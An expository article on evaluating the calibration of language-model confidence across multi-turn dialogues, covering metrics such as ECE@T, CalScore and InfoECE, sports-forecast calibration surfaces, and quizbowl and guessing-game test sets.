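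AUROC showed a different pattern, falling from 0.85 to 0.63 for sequence likelihood, rising from 0.56 to 0.73 for verbalized confidence, and staying near 0.86 for P(True). At turn two, verbalized confidence has a slightly better ECE than sequence likelihood (0.38 against 0.41), but neither ranks answers as well as P(True).

### What the pooled score hides

Cancellation between turns could explain why sequence likelihood has an ECE@D of only 9.4%, and so could good calibration at turns three to five. The published figures allow a partial check. If no errors cancelled, ECE@D would equal the average of the ECEs at the separate turns, weighted by the number of answers at each. Turns one and two have equal numbers of answers, and no later turn can have more. Without cancellation, the average ECE over turns three to five would therefore have to be about 4.7% if every conversation ran to the fifth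 turn, and lower if some ended sooner. Sequence likelihood scored 6.4% before any persuasion began, so it probably did not do that well after two or more hostile messages. Some cancellation is more likely, though how much it contributed is unknown.

Later turns can also be much worse than the first two. For Gemma's self-consistency on TriviaQA, ECE@1 was 30.7% and ECE@2 was 36.2%, but ECE@D was 46.8%. Pooling cannot raise ECE above the weighted average of the per-turn scores, so turns three to five must have averaged at least 55%. The first two scores leave out these larger errors, and ECE@D doesn't show which turns they came from.

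### Training a calibrator turn by turn

Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues then trained a calibrator, MTCal, to correct confidence scores by reducing ECE@T. They could not minimise ECE@T directly by gradient descent because its bins make it non-differentiable. The score changes abruptly when an answer's confidence crosses a bin boundary.

MTCal uses the accuracy of groups of answers as a substitute. The researchers sort the answers at each turn into bins by sequence likelihood and use the share of correct answers in each bin as the target for every answer in it. If 100 second-turn answers have likelihoods between 0.8 and 0.9 and 45 of them are right, the target for each answer is 0.45, whether or not it is right. The training loss is the squared difference between this target and the calibrator's confidence, averaged first over the turns of each conversation and then over conversations.

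The calibrator is a small two-layer neural network. Its input is the average of the language model's final hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next word. Training used 800 questions from each set and left the language model unchanged.

MTCal kept ECE@1 and ECE@2 below 10% for every model and question set. A calibrator trained on one question set worked almost as well on the other two. Some of the remaining error is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated system would score about 3% on 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins. Llama's drop from 5.0% at the first turn to 2.3% at the second is therefore weak evidence that calibration improved during the conversation.

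The comparison with DCal is the best evidence in the study for scoring turns separately. DCal has the same design but optimises ECE@D, the pooled score. On TriviaQA it reduced Llama's ECE@D to 8.4% but left ECE@2 at 21.3%, so most of the second-turn error remained.

A table that replaced each sequence likelihood with the accuracy of its bin at that turn would reduce MTCal's training loss to zero. The loss therefore rewards putting each turn's scores on the right scale, but not telling right answers from wrong ones within a bin. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues did not compare MTCal with such a table. Their closest comparison is Platt scaling, which left Llama's ECE@2 at 26.4%, as one would expect if a single curve had to fit all turns. It remains unclear how much of MTCal's advantage comes from reading hidden states and how much from correcting each turn separately.

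In both the training and test conversations, every message after the first question was meant to make the model change its answer. A calibrator trained on such data could learn to assign less confidence to answers given after pushback. It might then be underconfident at those turns if users were often right to object. ECE@T would detect this only if the test set included helpful objections. MTCal also needs access to hidden states, so outside researchers cannot apply it to closed commercial models.

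### Calibration surfaces for live forecasts

Sports statisticians had already worked on the same problem. During a basketball game, the broadcaster ESPN publishes a probability that the home team will win and updates it after almost every event. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) assesses these forecasts with a "calibration surface", which shows calibration as a function of both the forecast and the time at which ESPN made it.

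Yeh and colleagues first rescaled time so that 0 is the start of a game and 1 is the end of regulation play, and dropped overtime. They interpolated linearly between ESPN's updates so that every game had a forecast at every moment. They made a separate reliability diagram for each moment, using 1,213 games from the 2018–19 season. Late in a game most forecasts are close to 0 or 1, which would leave equal-width bins in the middle nearly empty. So they sorted the forecasts at each moment and split them into ten bins with equal numbers of games, about 121 in each.

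For each bin, they compared the median forecast with the share of games that the home team won, and put a confidence interval around that share. The textbook interval shrinks to nothing when a team wins all or none of the games in a bin, which often happens near the end. They therefore used the Wilson interval, which for $n$ games and an observed share $\bar{Y}$ is

$$\frac{n\bar{Y} + \kappa^2/2}{n+\kappa^2} \;\pm\; \frac{\kappa\sqrt{n}}{n+\kappa^2}\sqrt{\bar{Y}(1-\bar{Y}) + \frac{\kappa^2}{4n}}.$$

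The constant $\kappa$ sets the confidence level. With ten bins it is about 2.81 instead of the usual 1.96, because there are ten chances of a false alarm at each moment. Joining the ends of the intervals across forecasts and times gives an upper and a lower surface. The forecasts count as well calibrated if the plane on which the share of wins equals the forecast lies between the two surfaces. Because surfaces are hard to read, Yeh and colleagues also plotted how close the plane comes to crossing either surface at each moment.

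ESPN's forecasts were generally well calibrated at all times. Yeh and colleagues handled forecasts above 0.995 or below 0.005 separately. The home team won 553 of the 555 games in which ESPN put its chance of winning above 0.995 at some point, and one of the 343 games in which ESPN put it below 0.005.

Two simple models show what the method can and cannot detect. The first predicts the winner from the score difference but ignores home advantage. It was poorly calibrated at the start, when home advantage matters most, and improved as the score came to matter more. Analysing each moment separately showed when the error occurred. The second gives the home team a 59.3% chance throughout every game, which is the long-run share of home wins. It was judged well calibrated at all times even though it ignores the score. ECE@T has the same weakness, so Yeh and colleagues also compared Brier scores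 at each moment. They found no significant difference between ESPN's forecasts and a simple formula based on the score difference and ESPN's own pre-game forecast.

Passing the test does not rule out a moderate error at a single moment, because in a bin of 121 games with a win share near one half, the interval extends about 12 percentage points in each direction. An isolated crossing may also be a false alarm, because the correction allows for ten bins but not for the many moments at which the researchers draw a diagram.

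Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) dealt with both problems in *The Blown Lead Paradox*. They evaluated seven seasons of ESPN forecasts, for 8,265 basketball games and 1,848 American football games, at 20 fixed times. Their error bands cover all combinations of time and forecast bin at once and allow for the same teams appearing in many games. Only 2 of 196 combinations in basketball and 8 of 197 in football showed a clear error. Almost all of these were late in the game, in bins where the favourites always won and ESPN's forecasts were just short of certainty. The typical gap was 2.7 percentage points in basketball and 2.9 in football. With about 185 football games per combination, chance alone produces gaps of about that size.

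Unlike ECE@T, a calibration surface shows the direction of an error, which forecasts it affects and how uncertain the estimate is. ECE@T is more compact and lets readers compare methods directly. Both can use the same data, so a study that reports ECE@T could also publish the underlying reliability diagrams with uncertainty intervals.

### Dialogues that end at different turns

Every basketball game has the same regulation length, so all 1,213 games contribute to the surface at every moment. Dialogues usually vary in length, so only those with at least $T$ turns remain at turn $T$, and they may differ systematically from the ones that ended earlier.

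Suppose a system plays 100 easy and 100 hard guessing games. At every turn it reports a confidence of 0.7, and its guesses are right 80% of the time in easy games and 40% in hard ones. At the first turn, overall accuracy is 0.6, so ECE@1 is 0.1. If all the easy games end before turn five, accuracy at that turn is 0.4 and ECE@5 is 0.3. The score triples even though confidence and accuracy stay the same within each kind of game.

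The persuasion study selects conversations differently. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues ended each one as soon as the model changed its answer, because they wanted to follow the calibration of a single belief. The third turn therefore includes only conversations in which the first persuasive message failed, and the fifth turn only those in which three messages failed. If a model confidently switches from a right answer to a wrong one, the mistake counts once, and later turns exclude that conversation. ECE@5 covers only the answers that a model kept longest, so a low value would not show that long arguments do not harm calibration.

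One remedy is to score every turn using only the dialogues that reach the last one. This makes the turns comparable but leaves out the short dialogues, so the result may not apply to typical ones. Another is to run every dialogue to the same length, asking for an answer even after the model has changed its mind or found the solution. This preserves the mix of problems, but in a guessing game the later turns would include many solved games, in which high confidence is easy and correct. Those games would lower ECE@T and could hide poor calibration in the unsolved ones. A study could avoid this by scoring the solved games separately, as Yeh and colleagues' treatment of near-certain forecasts suggests. At a minimum, a study should report how many dialogues remain at each turn.

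### The cost of binning by turn and confidence

Scoring each turn separately and binning by confidence divides the data twice. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues collected 1,625 turns from 223 games in which models guess a secret city. A grid of ten stages and ten confidence bins would leave about 16 answers per cell. In such a cell, the earlier formula for small samples gives an average gap of 0.10 even for a perfectly calibrated system whose answers are right half the time. The table gives the same calculation for coarser grids, assuming equally full cells and independent answers.

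| Stages × confidence bins | Answers per cell | Expected gap under perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 162 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 5 | 81 | 0.04 |
| 4 × 10 | 41 | 0.06 |
| 10 × 10 | 16 | 0.10 |

Real grids are worse than this. The games last seven turns on average, so cells for later turns would have fewer answers than cells for early ones, and a model that usually reports 80% or 90% leaves most confidence bins nearly empty. Grouping turns into coarser stages has a different drawback, because one game can contribute several dependent answers to the same cell.

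Reducing the chance gap to 0.02 in every cell would take about 400 answers per cell. A ten-by-ten grid would then need 40,000 answers, or 4,000 games that all lasted ten turns. Sports data come closer to this than most language-model test sets do. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner had about 830 basketball games per cell, which gives a chance gap of at most 0.014.

A researcher with less data can use fewer stages. *nflWAR* (2018), for example, plots the calibration of football forecasts separately for each quarter. This is enough to find an error that lasts a whole quarter, but opposite errors early and late in a quarter can still cancel. InfoECE instead keeps the stages and drops the confidence bins.

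In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) had far too little data to estimate ECE reliably at each turn. Three commercial models each answered 15 questions, with four neutral follow-ups to each question, such as a request to elaborate. From the first turn to the fifth, ECE rose from 0.36 to 0.63 for GPT-5.2, fell from 0.35 to 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed at 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

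A control condition casts doubt on all of these figures. Harshavardhan put the same question to each model five times in separate conversations. Nothing carries over between these conversations, so ECE should have varied only by chance. Instead, it fell from 0.33 to 0.005 for Gemini and from 0.35 to 0.14 for GPT-5.2. The lack of carryover also counts against Harshavardhan's interpretation of Gemini's fall as a natural improvement in calibration. The questions are a likelier cause, because five of the 15 were open-ended and had no single correct answer. If a model's confidence is near 1, changing the marks on five of 15 answers can move ECE by about 0.33, roughly the size of Gemini's fall.

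## Test sets in which clues accumulate

The follow-up messages in the persuasion study and in Harshavardhan's experiment added no useful evidence. Such conversations can show that confidence changes without good reason. To check whether it changes by the right amount when there is good reason, researchers need questions on which the evidence grows.

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues set out the conditions such data must meet. Every turn must add information that narrows the range of answers or helps with the reasoning. The model must commit to an answer at every turn, so that a researcher can mark it right or wrong, and each dialogue must have a single reference answer throughout. Much familiar material fails one of these conditions. If a maths problem arrives one sentence at a time, the model often can't calculate an answer until the last quantity appears. In a chat where each turn brings a new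 subtask, a drop in accuracy may only mean that the later subtask was harder.

Some suitable questions are under-specified at first, as in the city game, where "Asia, inland" fits hundreds of places. Others are hard but have only one possible answer from the first clue on, and later clues make that answer easier to recognise. This difference affects how to interpret low accuracy at an early stage. Even the best-informed player cannot reliably name Bogor after four clues that also fit Chiang Mai. But a player who knows an obscure fact about an opera can answer a question that opens with it, so confidence after the first clue should depend on what the player knows.

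Caiqi Zhang and colleagues use two sets of under-specified questions, 20Q and GUESS, and two of fully specified ones, TrickMe and GRACE. The accuracies in the table are averages over all turns, given as a range across four models, the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

| Set | Answers possible at the first clue | Questions | Turns or sentences | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
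| 20Q | Many | 226 | 1,848 | 25–34% |
| GUESS | Many | 223 | 1,625 | 13–19% |
| TrickMe | One | 1,213 | 6,541 | 34–54% |
| GRACE | One | 243 | 1,236 | 27–48% |

### The Hinter-Guesser procedure

20Q follows the parlour game Twenty Questions, so every clue is the answer to a yes-or-no question about a secret thing. GUESS is the city game, in which the questions are open-ended. The obvious way to collect such games is to let one language model question another. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues decided against this because a questioner can waste turns on irrelevant or misleading questions, and then the evidence stops growing. They put the player who knows the secret in charge of the clues instead:

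1. A language model called the Hinter receives the secret.
2. At each turn, the Hinter gives a hint that is useful but does not give the answer away.
3. A language model called the Guesser names its best guess.
4. The Guesser also reports whether any other answer still fits the clues.
5. The game ends when the guess is right and the Guesser reports that nothing else fits. A right guess with rivals still open does not end it.
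6. The researchers discard every game that never gets that far and keep the others as fixed transcripts for testing models.

In one 20Q game, the first four turns establish that the object is human-made, usually found indoors, common in living rooms and larger than a book. The secret object is a television, but a sofa or a bookcase would also fit, so the Guesser should report that other answers remain possible even if it has guessed television.

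The check for other answers is only as reliable as the Guesser, because the procedure does not compare the clues with a list of all cities or household objects. If the Guesser overlooks another answer that fits the clues, the game ends too early, and if it wrongly thinks another answer fits, the game goes on too long.

### Quizbowl questions

The fully specified questions come from quizbowl, a competition between school or university teams. A moderator reads each question aloud, and a player who thinks they know the answer can interrupt by pressing a buzzer. Writers arrange the clues from hard to easy so that the most knowledgeable player can answer first. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question on *Madama Butterfly* that starts with the aria "Un bel dì" and ends by asking for the Puccini opera about an American lieutenant and Cio-Cio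 San.

A clue that is hard for people may be easy for a computer. A simple search system could answer the opera question from the aria's name alone. Wallace and colleagues therefore built a tool that showed question writers a system's top five guesses, the words it relied on, and the point where it first got the answer right. One writer began a question on Brahms with the name of an archivist, Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system identified Brahms from the name, which appears in his Wikipedia article. The writer then described Pohl's job instead of naming him, and the system wrongly guessed Chopin.

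The resulting set, TrickMe, has 1,213 questions by 115 authors. They are not harder for people. In a trial with 60 TrickMe questions and 60 standard ones, players got 90% of the TrickMe questions and 84% of the standard ones right, a difference that chance could explain. But the authors wrote the questions to fool a search engine and a small neural network. By 2025, GPT-4 could reach 80% accuracy after only 60% of the clues, so the set no longer has many stages at which a strong model should be unsure.

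That figure comes from *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a harder set of 243 questions. Six writers and ten editors produced them with a tool that showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. The writers had to keep GPT-3.5 from answering correctly until at least the second-to-last sentence. GPT-4's accuracy on the finished questions rises from 7% after a fifth of the clues to 52% after all of them. Every sentence of a question points to the answer on its own, so the evidence is sufficient from the start if sufficiency means that only one answer is possible. GPT-4 still almost always fails at that stage.

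Accuracies from different studies of these sets are hard to compare. Sung and colleagues found that models were two to four times as accurate on TrickMe as on GRACE. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues found much closer accuracies on the two sets, at 54% and 48% for the larger Llama model. The studies used different models, and they may also have marked answers or divided the questions differently.

### CalScore

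Sung and colleagues also wanted a score that would penalise a model most for being confidently wrong while people are still unsure, since that is when a user is least likely to notice the mistake. They call it CalScore. For a question with $T$ clues, let $c_t$ be the model's confidence after clue $t$, let $g_t$ be 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let $h_t$ be the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. Then

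$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t\right), \qquad r(x) = \frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The function $r$ is nearly a straight line and only converts the range from −1 to 1 into a range from 0 to 1. A CalScore of 0 is the best possible, and the score for a whole test set is the average over its questions.

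Suppose a question has four clues.

| Clue | Teams already right ($h_t$) | Model's guess | Confidence | $(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | 0.8 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Right | 0.6 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Right | 0.9 | +0.09 |

The last column averages about −0.20, which gives a CalScore of 0.61. Without the weights $(1-h_t)$, the average would be +0.05 and the score 0.47. The model gets almost no credit for its confident, correct answer at clue 4 because nearly every team knew the answer by then.

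Despite its name, CalScore is closer to a measure of quizbowl skill than of calibration. If a guess has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected contribution is $(1-h_t)(2q-1)\,c_t$, which grows with $c_t$ whenever $q$ is above one half. A model would therefore do best to report 1 when its chance of being right is 70% and 0 when it is 30%, whereas the Brier score is best when the model reports the true chance. A calibrated model that was right half the time and always reported 0.5 would have a CalScore of about 0.5. To score 0, a model would have to be right and fully confident at every clue before any team had answered.

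The weights are also open to some interpretation, because Sung and colleagues describe $h_t$ both as the share of humans who have answered correctly and as correct buzzes divided by all buzzes so far. The example uses the first description. Under the second, one early correct buzz would set $h_t$ to 1 and reduce the clue's weight to zero, even if no other team had buzzed.

When Sung and colleagues tested six models with verbalized confidence, GPT-4 had the best (lowest) CalScore, at 0.588, followed by GPT-4o at 0.604. The order was reversed on ECE, where GPT-4 scored 0.259 and GPT-4o scored 0.224. All six models had higher error with the human weights than without them, and Sung and colleagues conclude that CalScore detects failures that other metrics miss. Part of the increase is built in, because the weights discount late clues and the question writers ordered the clues so that a model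 is most likely to be right on the late ones.

### Humans against models

Sung and colleagues collected the human data in three live competitions with 93 matches, in which 17 human teams played one another and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B). The matches yielded 1,749 data points on when teams buzzed and whether they were right. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams, especially early in the questions. In one match, GPT-4o interrupted a question about Van Gogh's self-portraits to answer "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while the human team waited and won 10.

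A separate survey helps distinguish calibration from knowledge. Fifteen players each worked through 35 to 40 questions, guessing after every clue and noting whether they would have buzzed. For most of a typical question, players with a right guess would have buzzed more than half the time, while models with a right guess buzzed less than 45% of the time. Players with a wrong guess were usually less likely to buzz than models with a wrong guess. Three quarters of the players were less accurate than the best models for most of a question, yet in the live matches most human teams had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. Sung and colleagues conclude that people know less than the models but are generally better calibrated.

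The models often did not buzz when their answer was right, but this is weak evidence of underconfidence because it depends on a threshold that the researchers chose. They set it using ordinary quizbowl questions, and the GPT models had to give their answer a probability of about 0.97 before buzzing. A lower threshold would have produced more right buzzes but also more wrong ones, so the threshold cannot explain why the models buzzed wrongly so often.

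The choice of questions might explain this. The instructions encouraged writers to include clues that drew confident wrong guesses from GPT-3.5, and nobody wrote clues to mislead people in the same way. An earlier pair of matches shows how much this can matter. A system from the company Studio Ousia beat a team of expert players 475–200 on regular questions. When Wallace and colleagues put the same system against a comparable team on questions written to fool a search engine, it lost 300–30. GRACE is thus good for finding overconfidence, but it probably overstates how common overconfidence is on questions not designed to cause it.

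A 2026 competition used this format and added images to some of the clues. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes a system built for it that buzzes only when a small GPT-4.1 model states a confidence of at least 0.9. A wrong answer lost half as many points as a right one earned, so buzzing would raise the score on average whenever the chance of being right was above one third. The system buzzed on 94% of the questions and had the highest score on the leaderboard, but only 72.5% of its buzzes were right. Its stated confidence was therefore at least 17 percentage points too high, on average, when it buzzed.

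### What the stopping rule selects

20Q and GUESS contain only games that ended with a right guess and a report that no other answer fitted. The discarded games include those whose clues were never enough, in which confidence should stay low to the end. Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence at the last turn of each of 250 games. The researchers keep 200 games, in which 90% of its last guesses are right, and discard 50, in which all are wrong. The model looks perfectly calibrated at the last turn of the published games, but its accuracy over all 250 is 0.72, so its confidence is 0.18 too high. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues don't report how many games they discarded, so readers cannot estimate the size of this effect.

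Stopping on a right guess can also make accuracy rise by itself. A Guesser given worthless clues might be right one time in five by luck and always report that no other answer fits. Every game in the set would then be a run of wrong guesses followed by one right guess, so the Guesser's accuracy would be 0 at every turn before the last and 1 at the last, although it had learned nothing. The check for other answers limits this effect if the Guesser performs it well. The effect is also weaker when the tested model guesses differently from the Guesser.

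The published accuracies suggest that the tested models often differ from the Guesser. Qwen 2.5 7B was right on 12.9% of the 1,625 turns in GUESS, or about 210. If there is one game per city, there are 223 last turns, so Qwen must have failed to name the city at the end of at least 13 games, even though the clues were enough for the Guesser. If any of Qwen's right answers came before the last turn, it failed in more games.

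Each transcript stops where the Guesser succeeded, so its length depends on the outcome. InfoECE measures each turn's position as a fraction of that length, which no system would have in the middle of a real conversation.

The quizbowl sets have no such stopping rule, but the way they are written also tends to make accuracy rise as clues accumulate. Writers put the easiest clue last, and GRACE's writers had to make the early sentences hard enough that GPT-3.5 still answered incorrectly. In all four sets, a system that became more confident with every clue would usually be changing its confidence in the right direction, whether or not it understood the clues.

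### Reading a transcript instead of playing

In these experiments, the tested model reads a finished exchange and adds a guess. The questions appear under the assistant's name, as if the model had asked them, but it chose none of them. Because every model sees the same clues at the same turn, a difference in calibration cannot come from one model having asked better questions. The model's confidence also doesn't affect what it sees next.

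In practice, an overconfident system asks for too little information, so it bases its next judgement on less evidence than it should. A fixed transcript can't show this effect, because it contains every clue regardless of how confident the model was. As Caiqi Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves out much of ordinary conversation, including changes of topic and corrections of earlier statements. The clues come in a fixed order too, so no model sees the fifth without the fourth. Li and colleagues avoid this restriction by combining pieces of evidence freely.

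In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, Yizhe Zhang, Lu and Jaitly test whether a model can plan a line of inquiry by having it question a judge who knows the secret. Live play like this makes calibration harder to compare, because two models would reach turn five with different evidence. The one that asked better questions might look better calibrated only because its last guesses were easier. A study could separate questioning skill from calibration by recording the live games and having every model also read the others' transcripts.

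## Grouping by share of information received: InfoECE

Games in 20Q and GUESS last seven or eight turns on average, but their lengths vary, so later scores in a series of ECE@T values cover only the longer games. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues designed InfoECE to treat the last turn of a four-turn game and the last turn of a twelve-turn game as the same stage. It assigns each turn a position between the start and end of its own dialogue, groups answers by that position, and compares mean confidence with mean accuracy in each group.

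### From turns to levels

Let dialogue $d$ have $L_d$ turns. The information level of turn $i$ is its share of the dialogue's length:

$$s_{d,i} = \frac{i}{L_d}.$$

The first turn of a four-turn dialogue has level 0.25, and the last turn of any dialogue has level 1. The next step is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins and put each answer into the bin that contains its level. For bin $b$, let $\text{conf}_b$ be the mean confidence of its answers and $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are correct. InfoECE is the plain average of the gaps:

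$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

The formula resembles that of ECE, but it bins answers by the share of information received instead of by confidence. Two answers with confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 share a bin if the model gave them at the same point in their dialogues.

Take two dialogues, one with two turns and one with four, and two bins, for levels up to 0.5 and levels above 0.5.

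| Dialogue | Turn | Level | Confidence | Answer | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Wrong | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | Right | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Wrong | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Wrong | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Right | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | Right | 2 |

Bin 1 has a mean confidence of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0, so its gap is 0.4. Bin 2 has a mean confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 1, so its gap is 0.2. InfoECE is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. With a single bin for all six answers, the gap would be only 0.1, because overconfidence in the first half of each dialogue would offset underconfidence in the second.

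The score of 0.3 does not show that the error changed direction. For this reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate measure of overconfidence alongside ECE. For InfoECE, it is enough to report the signed gap at each level, here +0.4 and −0.2, or to plot mean confidence and mean accuracy against the level, as Caiqi Zhang and colleagues do.

InfoECE also depends on which bin includes each boundary. Levels are fractions with small denominators, so they often fall exactly on a boundary, as two of the six do in the example. If level 0.5 belonged to the second bin instead of the first, InfoECE would be 0.18. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues allow bins of equal width or with equal numbers of answers, but do not state in their paper which kind they used or how many bins.

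Grouping by level needs less data than a grid of stages and confidence bins. With ten levels, each group has about 160 answers from GUESS. Grouping by level also removes the sudden jumps of ECE, because an answer's level does not depend on its confidence, so a small change in confidence cannot move the answer into another group. If each confidence changes by at most 0.01, InfoECE also changes by at most 0.01.

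### Errors that cancel within a level

Despite these advantages, InfoECE can miss large errors in confidence when they cancel within a level. Suppose a level holds two answers, a wrong one with confidence 0.9 and a right one with confidence 0.1. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap is 0 and InfoECE treats the level as perfectly calibrated. Ordinary ECE puts the two answers into different confidence bins, each with a gap of 0.9, so ECE within that level is 0.9.

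InfoECE uses only the mean confidence at each level, so shuffling the confidences among the answers at a level does not change the score.

In general, a level's gap can be smaller than the ECE within that level but never larger. To see why, sort the $n_b$ answers at level $b$ into confidence bins, with $n_{b,k}$ answers in bin $k$. The level's accuracy and mean confidence are weighted averages over these bins, so

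$$\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_k \frac{n_{b,k}}{n_b}(\text{acc}_{b,k} - \text{conf}_{b,k})\Bigr| \le \sum_k \frac{n_{b,k}}{n_b}\bigl|\text{acc}_{b,k} - \text{conf}_{b,k}\bigr| = \text{ECE}_b.$$

The middle step uses the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal when no two confidence bins have errors in opposite directions. Averaging over levels shows that InfoECE never exceeds the average ECE within levels. Cancellation between bins can therefore make InfoECE low, but not high.

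As with ECE@T, a system that cannot tell good guesses from bad ones can still score exactly 0 by giving every answer a confidence equal to the mean accuracy at its level. A system that gave confidence 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would also score 0. At a level where half the answers are right, a system that did the opposite would get the same score.

In Tran's persuasion test, verbalized confidence has an InfoECE of about 0.33 if each of the two turns counts as a level, while its ECE averaged 0.44 over those turns. The InfoECE gap grew slightly between the turns, from 0.31 to 0.34, while ECE fell.

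Cancellation matters less when a model's confidence is nearly the same for every answer. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) examines systems that use their confidence to decide whether to retrieve more documents. At a retrieval depth of three, 2,293 of a Mistral model's 2,457 stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. With 93% of the answers in one confidence bin, errors in different bins can offset each other only slightly, so the overall gap must be close to ECE.

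Comparing mean confidence with accuracy at each depth is enough to catch a correction that fails at later depths, as the same experiment shows. The researchers fitted a correction to the confidences the model stated before any retrieval, then applied it at later depths. In the top bin at depth three, mean confidence was 0.93 and accuracy was 0.79. The correction lowered mean confidence to 0.56, turning overconfidence of 14 percentage points into underconfidence of 23.

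Two additions would make it harder for a system with uninformative confidence to score well on InfoECE. A study could split each level into two or three confidence bins, which would expose the pair at 0.9 and 0.1 with less data than a full grid needs. It could also report AUROC within each level, which would be 0.5 for a system that used the level's mean accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

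### A level that depends on the future

A turn's information level depends on the total length of the game, which is not available to a model during play. The fourth clue is at level 0.8 in a five-turn game and 0.2 in a twenty-turn game, even if the clues so far are identical. A running system therefore could not use a correction fitted separately to each level.

The dependence on length can also make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose a system plays 200 games, each of which ends when it answers correctly. Its first guess is right half the time, and it reports a confidence of 0.5 in each first guess. After a wrong guess, it receives a decisive second clue and answers correctly with a confidence of 1. Confidence matches accuracy at both turns, so ECE@1 and ECE@2 are 0.

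InfoECE instead groups the same answers by level, the share of information received. The 100 wrong first guesses come from two-turn games, so their level is 0.5. The 100 right first guesses come from one-turn games, so their level is 1, and they share a bin with the 100 right second guesses.

| Level | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
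| 1 | 200 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

InfoECE is 0.375, and the system could lower it only by knowing in advance which first guesses were right. This value is consistent with the triangle inequality because ECE within each level is just as high. A high InfoECE therefore shows that confidence differs from accuracy among answers at the same level, but not necessarily that the system misjudged the evidence it had.

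The problem arises when a game's length depends on whether the answers are right. The stopping rule of 20Q and GUESS creates this dependence, but the effect should be weaker than in the example because the tested models often guess differently from the Guesser. In the quizbowl sets, writers fixed the number of clues before any model answered, so length cannot depend on the models' answers. If all dialogues have the same length, each level is a single turn.

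The easiest way to avoid the problem is to group by something the system knows at the time, such as the number of clues or retrieval steps so far. But this brings back the difficulty InfoECE was designed to solve, since fewer dialogues remain at later turns.

### Turns as a stand-in for information

InfoECE assumes that every turn of a dialogue supplies an equal share of its information, but clues are rarely equally informative. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal that can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. One question about gills is enough to identify the shark, but to identify the penguin the player also needs to know whether the animal lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

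Information theory offers a better unit. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measures the uncertainty in a guessing game as $\log_2 N$ bits, where $N$ is the number of candidates that still fit, and the information in a turn as the resulting drop in uncertainty. Halving the number of candidates provides one bit. If a game starts with $N_0$ candidates and $N_i$ remain after turn $i$, the share of information received is

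$$1 - \frac{\log_2 N_i}{\log_2 N_0}.$$

The table compares this share with the InfoECE level when the animal is a penguin.

| Clue | Candidates left | Level by turns | Level by bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no gills | Dolphin, penguin, turtle | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| It lays eggs | Penguin, turtle | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| It has feathers | Penguin | 1 | 1 |

Measuring in bits would also make the level independent of the dialogue's length. A system could compute its level during play, because the formula uses only the number of candidates at the start and the number left. A clue that ruled nothing out would raise $i/L_d$ but not this level. A dialogue would reach level 1 only when a single candidate remained, so one that ended before then would stay below 1.

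Someone has to supply the list of candidates, which is simple for four animals but laborious for GUESS, where a clue might be any statement about any city in the world. The formula also treats all remaining candidates as equally likely, although a player may have good reason to consider Bangkok more likely than a small town.

*GuessingGame* (2025) does not use a fixed list of possible objects. In one of its two methods, a language model rates how well possible objects fit the answers so far, and a program turns the ratings into a probability distribution. The information gain is how far this distribution moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The list of objects starts empty and grows during the game, so there is no initial uncertainty from which to calculate a share. A misleading clue that moved the distribution towards wrong answers would also count as a large gain.

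Counting candidates would not help with quizbowl questions either. Only one answer fits even the first clue, so the level computed from bits would be 1 throughout, although the chance that a given model identifies the answer grows during the question.

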